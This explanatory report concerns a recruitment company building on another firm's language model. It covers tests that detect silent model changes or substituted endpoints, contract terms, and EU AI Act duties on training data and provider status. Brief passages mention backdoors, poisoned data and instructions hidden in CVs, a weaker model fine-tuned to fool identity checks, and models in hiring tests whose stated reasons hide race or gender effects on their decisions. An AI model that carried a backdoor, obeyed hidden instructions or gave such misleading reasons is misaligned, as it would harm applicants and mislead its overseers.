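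A failed request is inconvenient, but it stops the company from using an untested model by accident. According to Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support site, customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can keep a fixed version only until Microsoft retires it. Microsoft then upgrades standard deployments region by region, sometimes before customers in a region can get the new version separately, so the recruitment company might have to test the replacement in another region.

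Tests and prompts stored with a provider can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its hosted prompts and evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026. The company using the model should keep its own copies of its tests and prompts.

### Testing whether an interface serves the same model

A fixed version name doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. A host may quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save money, and faults can also change how it behaves. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At worst, they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reported.

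Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the interface, and collects several answers from each. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the two sets of answers is then

D = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

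Suppose answers within each set match at 20 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at 17. D is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, software repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates D. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the two sources probably differ.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantisation with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts serve a model, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

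A difference does not necessarily make an application worse, since the measured distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding tasks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and that different serving software could cause false alarms. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the interface, but it ranks that answer against answers from a local copy of the model, and a customer of a closed model has no trusted copy. The customer can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare this month's answers with last month's, but that cannot reveal a substitution already in place last month.

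Later methods made frequent monitoring much cheaper. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to model endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. This costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, against $146 for the earlier test. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had 3 of these in a combined 11.3 years of tracking, and the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years. Nobody confirmed the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded returned the probabilities this method needs.

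The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model gives each about half the time even at temperature 0. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time. If the tie is exact, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 1/4, but this happens on all five test prompts only about once in a thousand checks. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched a notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

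This method works best at temperature 0, a setting that newer Claude models do not support. Frequent checking also produces false alarms, and an hourly test with a 1 per cent error rate would raise about 88 a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) therefore adds up evidence over time with a statistic designed for continuous monitoring.

Resellers add another risk because they may send requests to a cheaper model than the customer chose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a largely unregulated market of such "shadow" interfaces. *KBF* (2026) tries to identify the model behind an interface by testing which facts it can recall. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to imitate a stronger one and pass such checks. It also notes that most methods cannot estimate what share of requests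 a reseller has diverted. The recruitment company can avoid much of this risk by buying directly from the provider or an authorised cloud platform. When a monitor raises an alarm, the company should rerun its own tests, because none of these methods measures whether the rankings are still fair.

### What a contract can add

A contract can require the provider to disclose changes that outsiders could otherwise only infer from tests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* gives company boards a checklist for suppliers of AI models, including advance notice of updates, the ability to roll back, access to logs, joint handling of incidents and an exit plan. Within one business day of a significant change, managers should be able to show what changed, whom it affected and which controls worked.

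The recruitment company could ask for these terms:

- **Notice of changes.** The clause should cover quantisation, safety filters and hidden instructions as well as retirement.
- **Access to logs.** For each request, the provider would report the exact model version and any filter that altered the answer.
- **Audit rights.** An independent reviewer could inspect the provider's change records without showing trade secrets to the company.
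- **A warranty about training data.** The provider might promise that it obtained the data lawfully. The company could claim compensation if this proved false, but it still couldn't check the data, and the promise is no evidence that the rankings are fair.

The large providers' published retirement policies cover only a small part of this list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft commit to notice periods of different lengths. Anthropic also lets customers export their usage by model and access key. This export helps customers find applications that still call an old model, but it can't be used to reconstruct an answer. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies contain no audit rights and no warranties about training data, so the company has to look for these in the commercial terms or negotiate them.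 A small customer may have little bargaining power, but it can consider notice periods when choosing a provider.

### An inventory of components

Software companies often keep a bill of materials, which CLS Blue Sky Blog describes as a formal record of a program's components and their supply chain relationships. An AI application can have one too. The recruitment company's bill of materials would list the model, system prompt, embedding model, search index, tools and any fine-tuning set, each with a version and an owner. If the provider announced a fault in one model version, the company could quickly find every application that uses that version.

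For a closed model, the inventory can record the provider, the exact version name, the retirement date, the platform, the public training summary and any documents the provider supplied on request. It can include a hash of the weights only if the company has downloaded them. The record of the model's supply chain remains incomplete. For GPT-6 Astra, the company can list the three earlier GPT models named in OpenAI's public summary as upstream components and mark the unnamed ones as unknown.

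Each entry should also state whether the company checked the information or the provider supplied it. Otherwise, a colleague who reads "training data: lawfully obtained" a year later may assume that someone at the company verified it. Blank fields are also ambiguous, because they may mean that a component has no upstream data or that nobody asked. An entry such as "Requested on 3 November, provider declined" is more useful, and it gives the company a reason to ask again when the model changes.

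## What does the law require of those who build on another company's model?

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used in high-risk AI systems, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the recruitment assistant is high-risk. The EU amended Article 10 in 2026 but did not settle whether it applies to the training data of a model bought from another company.

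The Act gives separate duties to a system's provider, who develops it and puts it into use under its own name, and its deployer, who uses it at work. The recruitment company is both. Most of the duties fall on it as the provider, even though another company trained the model.

### Article 10 after the amendment

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, distinguishes two kinds of high-risk system. Under paragraph 1, a system that uses "techniques involving the training of AI models with data" needs training, validation and testing sets that meet quality criteria. (Developers use a validation set to adjust a model's settings during development.) Under paragraph 6, if developers use no such techniques, the criteria apply only to the testing sets.

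Paragraph 2 requires the builder to manage and examine matters including the origin of the data, the original purpose of any personal data, labelling and cleaning, assumptions about what the data measures, possible biases, and gaps that prevent compliance. Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Paragraph 4 adds that the data must suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

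Complying takes some work even when the rules cover only testing data. If 4 per cent of the company's applicants have had a career break of two years or more, a representative test set of 3,000 CVs contains 120 such applicants. Even if the assistant handles all 120 correctly, the company can conclude only that the assistant's failure rate for this group is probably below 2.5 per cent. Paragraph 3 allows a combination of data sets to meet the requirements, so the company can add a second set of only CVs with career breaks.

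The amendment moved the rule on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to a new Article 4a. The rule lets builders process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. The company can often avoid using such data by testing with pairs of invented CVs, which contain no real applicants' data.

Paragraph 6 is narrower than the summary on the European Commission's website, which is not legally binding and describes the requirements as applying to all datasets used in high-risk systems, even when no model is trained.

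### Whether pretraining data counts

Article 3(29) defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's learnable parameters, which in a language model are the weights. The system prompt, the hiring policies and the CVs therefore seem to fall outside the definition. The 2,000 ratings fall inside it if the company fine-tunes a model on them. The provider's corpus is harder to classify, because the provider used it to fit the weights that the assistant uses, but did so before the assistant existed.

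*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two readings of "training data". The narrow reading covers only the data used for fine-tuning at the system level, while the broad one also includes the data used to train the model. The paper discusses which reading applies in connection with personal data, whose origin and original purpose a builder must document. The answer would matter just as much for the rules on bias and representativeness.

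On the narrow reading, Article 10 requires a company that doesn't fine-tune to govern only its test data. Nobody would have to show that the pretraining corpus is suitable for hiring, because the Act's separate rules for model providers mainly require documentation and a copyright policy, not representative data. The company would have to address bias inherited from the model through its tests and its other duties.

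On the broad reading, the company would also have to know where the personal data in the provider's corpus came from and examine its trillions of words for biases that could affect applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this reading would oblige the provider to give the company the information it needs. Much of that information probably exists, because providers already have to document their data for the authorities, but Gardhouse and colleagues expect builders to have difficulty getting it.

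The wording of Article 10 supports both the broad reading, under which builders must examine the model's training corpus, and the narrow reading, under which they need not. The assistant's learnable parameters are the model's weights, and somebody did fit them to the corpus, which favours the broad reading. But Article 10 concerns the data on the basis of which a *system* is developed, and the Act treats models and systems separately. The disclosure rules also favour the narrow reading. They require providers to disclose their measures against bias to the authorities but not to builders, which would be strange if builders had to examine the same corpus for bias. A supporter of the broad reading can reply that providers also have a general duty to supply what builders need to comply, and that this duty can cover the missing information.

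### Whether the provider trained the model lawfully

Gardhouse and colleagues use data protection law to support the broad reading. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. Under that opinion, Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a company that deploys another company's model containing personal data may have to assess whether the provider trained it lawfully, including by examining the sources of the data.

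The duty depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board regards a model as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could get personal data out of it is insignificant, whether by deliberate extraction or through ordinary prompts. Researchers have extracted long memorised passages from several commercial models, so the recruitment company shouldn't assume that its model is anonymous just because the provider says so.

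The depth of a deployer's assessment depends on the risks to the people concerned, and the Board does not expect every deployer to repeat a regulator's investigation. The company should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the training broke the law. It can start with the provider's public summary, ask the provider specific questions about personal data, and test whether the model reveals details about people when retrieval is off. It should keep the answers, including any refusal. A refusal does not prove that the training was unlawful, but a company that never asked would struggle to show that it had made an assessment.

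The company could also lose the model its assistant depends on. The Board recognises that regulators may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model, although they must act proportionately.

The Opinion offers only limited support for the broad reading of Article 10. The duty to check whether training was lawful comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a company can fulfil it without treating the whole corpus as its own training data. Gardhouse and colleagues connect the two laws through the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks. Under the AI Act, deployers must use the information they receive from the system's provider in preparing this assessment, and that provider can pass on only what it has obtained from the model provider. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for requiring a builder to show that the entire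 corpus is representative.

### Three versions of the recruitment assistant

The company's duties under Article 10 depend on how it builds the assistant:

| Version | Data covered on the narrow reading | Added on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Test CVs | The model provider's training data |
| Prompt with retrieval | Test CVs and test questions about the policies | The model provider's training data, and probably the data behind the embedding model |
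| Fine-tuned | The 2,000 ratings with their CVs, any validation set, and the test data | The model provider's training data |

On the narrow reading, a company takes on more duties when it adds data that it has checked. If it only writes a prompt, it can ignore Article 10's rules for training data, even though all the assistant's learned behaviour comes from a corpus the company has never seen. If it fine-tunes the model on 2,000 ratings that somebody has read in full, the rules apply to those ratings.

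The company could also use the same ratings without fine-tuning. For each new applicant, search software could fetch the five most similar past cases and put them in the context as examples. If recruiters had marked applicants down for career breaks, these examples could pass on the bias. On the wording of Article 3(29), however, the ratings would not be training data, because they would not be used to fit learnable parameters. A company that chose retrieval to avoid the rules would still face the same risk of discrimination and should check the ratings just as carefully.

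Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty arguably covers retrieved ratings and policies as well as CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues think it suits a single check better than an agent whose inputs keep changing.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour. The measures must address, where appropriate, poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. In all three versions, the company therefore has to consider backdoors and instructions hidden in CVs, however "training data" is interpreted. The Act doesn't require the company to show that a model has no backdoors, which would be impossible, but it does have to explain why its measures are appropriate to the risk. A fixed limit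 on what the sending tool can do is easier to defend than an instruction in the prompt.

### A checklist made with a bank

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied a system much like the prompt-only version. Researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The system uses another company's model, without fine-tuning, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Recruiters make the final decision.

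The team turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documents into 94 requirements and 488 questions. Its version of Article 10 refers only to testing data, which in effect adopts the narrow reading. This is useful evidence of how a large employer's specialists apply the Act, but it does not bind regulators or courts.

Many of the data questions concern assumptions that a technical test could miss. Does the company treat similar qualifications from different countries as equal? Does the test measure skills the job needs, or stand-ins for them? Do the labels for "successful" past candidates repeat an old imbalance in hiring? Other questions cover who labelled the test data and why any personal data was originally collected. If a model helped prepare the test data, the builder also has to consider the errors it may have introduced. For instance, a model that misreads foreign CVs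 could remove the details needed to detect unfair scores.

The study also lists examples of evidence and indicates what an open model would add:

| Question for the builder | Evidence available with any model | Additional evidence with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Which features of a CV do you assume predict performance? | Prompt templates, expert evidence, and tests that remove one feature and compare the scores | Analysis of the features' importance inside the model |
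| What is the system's objective, and how does it compute it? | Reasons for the choice of metrics, and the provider's model card | Details of the scoring steps |
| What helps recruiters interpret a score? | Explanations based on the system's outputs | Methods that trace a score through the model's internal representations |
| Could a fault in another company's system cause errors? | Version control, fallback procedures and monitoring | Internal tests for worse results after a model change |

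The builder of a closed system can produce everything in the middle column. The removal tests resemble the paired tests described earlier and give direct evidence of what affects a score. The last column probably overstates what open models make possible. Access to the weights allows more kinds of analysis, but even the companies that train these models struggle to fully explain how the models reach an answer.

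The builder can't get the full description of the training process, or the reasons for the provider's main design choices, because the Act reserves them for the authorities. With a closed model, the builder therefore has to answer no to the checklist question about whether it can see the whole computation, including the parts that another company's components perform. Punzi and colleagues note that the builder is still legally responsible for the conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the builder does this assessment itself, so outside bodies may not notice a missing answer before the system goes into use.

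Article 25(4) partly remedies this by requiring the builder and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the builder needs. The AI Office can recommend template terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues report that it had not yet published any. They point to sample clauses from other bodies, but a small customer may be unable to persuade a large provider to accept them.

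The gaps can also affect applicants. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The reasons the assistant gives are a poor basis for this explanation, because models in hiring tests changed their decisions according to race or gender without mentioning either. The company should rely on the logged criteria, the recruiter's decision and its test results.

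Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the checklist with users in working recruitment systems. The checklist helps a company find missing evidence, but completing it does not guarantee that the company complies with the Act.

### When a customer becomes the provider of a system

Under Article 25, a business takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A business can change a system's purpose without doing any training.

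Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example that closely matches the recruitment assistant. A company sends job descriptions and CVs to a general-purpose system with a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. According to Schnurr, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

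Less formal uses are harder to classify. A company may buy a general assistant for all its staff, and some recruiters may use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this is close enough to evaluating candidates to make the company a provider. A low threshold would cover many ordinary users and, in Schnurr's view, could undermine the Act's focus on serious risks. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, which have an interest in this question. The law is still unclear, but the company can reduce the uncertainty by deciding which uses it permits and recording the decision.

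The original provider normally has to cooperate with the business that takes over its duties, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. The recruitment company should therefore read the usage policy before it starts building, and avoid a model whose provider forbids use in recruitment, even if that model is cheaper.

### Updates that restart the assessment

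A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change to a system bought from a vendor becomes the system's provider.

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess employees for promotion, adds attendance and performance records, and has it analyse video recordings. Unless the original assessment covered these changes, they would probably amount to a substantial modification.

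The legal effect of smaller changes is less clear. The retailer might use the tool for every type of job, retrain it on the last 12 months of applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Each change could alter who gets an interview, but its legal effect depends partly on whether it was foreseen and covered in the initial assessment.

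The recruitment company will face the last case whenever its provider retires a model. It can prepare by describing the replacement procedure in its first assessment, including the tests a new model must pass and the results that would block it. It could treat prompt changes the same way. The hiring experiments showed that extra detail in a prompt can bring out a bias, and a rule that covered only retraining would not apply to such a change.

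Schnurr points out that builders have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A builder might want a scope so broad that almost any update fits within it, but a broad scope is credible only if the evidence covers it.

### How much fine-tuning makes a new model

Fine-tuning can also make a business the provider of a new general-purpose *model*, which brings a different set of duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is

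C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens processed, counting repeated passes. If the company trains all the weights of the same model, N cancels out and only the tokens matter. For a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3, the threshold would be about 2 trillion. The company's ratings contain one million tokens, so three passes over them would use about one two-millionth of the original computing power.

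Customers of closed models often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one that poses systemic risk. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the ratings for three passes would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, far below either limit.

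*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) still says it is unclear when a fine-tuner becomes a provider, and suggests that guidance might consider how much the model's behaviour changes. The compute threshold is easier to apply but measures risk poorly, because fine-tuning on a few thousand bad examples can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

The recruitment company would remain the provider of a high-risk *system* even if it did no fine-tuning. By keeping its fine-tuning below the one-third threshold, it avoids only the additional duties of a model provider.

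### Dates, guidelines and standards

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Discrimination and data protection law already applies to the recruitment assistant.

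The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the final version had no clear date. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have published that version, or its planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on responsibilities along the value chain. Builders therefore still lack an official answer on whether Article 10 covers a bought-in model's pretraining data.

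The European Commission is also preparing a form for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027. The duty to carry out this assessment covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. A private employer would normally be exempt, but a city council using the same assistant would have to complete the form before putting the assistant into use.

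Technical standards could give builders more certainty. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The first standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, covers the builder's quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. According to the European Parliament, the other standards were still in development that month.

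The unfinished standards include prEN 18284, on the quality of datasets. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page describes methods for measuring whether training, validation and test data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, which outlines the June 2025 draft, also lists poisoned data, labels, the retirement of datasets, and the independence of test data. Independence matters to a builder that makes thousands of test CVs by rewording a few originals. The recruitment company cannot apply these methods to training data it cannot see, so the standard may help it mainly with its own data.

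To speed up the work, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that selected standards could skip the final formal vote if an earlier consultation went well. They would leave comments from that consultation for the next version, so the first edition could contain known weaknesses.

Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) cites China's National Data Administration as saying that European bodies have also adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard on training-data quality. This standard is separate from prEN 18284. A builder can use it as a guide, but its adoption alone does not create a presumption of compliance with Article 10.

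### Vendor models in American banks

In 2011, long before companies began to build on language models, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance that covered models customers couldn't fully inspect. It told banks to validate their own use of vendor models. Banks were to ask the vendor for evidence about the model's design, testing and limitations, find out about the data used to develop it, and assess how well that data represented their own situation.

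The supervisors accepted that a vendor might not reveal its code. In that case, the bank was to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input, and on comparisons with other models. It also had to monitor the results and plan for losing the vendor's product. The guidance treated development data as relevant even when the bank had done no training, but how much checking it required depended on the risk and the access available.

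For the recruitment company, this approach would mean asking the provider how much the corpus covers its labour markets, and testing the assistant more thoroughly on CVs from those markets if the provider does not answer. The 2011 guidance applied to banks' models, such as those that estimate credit losses, and not to employers in general. A bank that builds a similar assistant today should check whether later guidance has replaced it or excludes generative AI.
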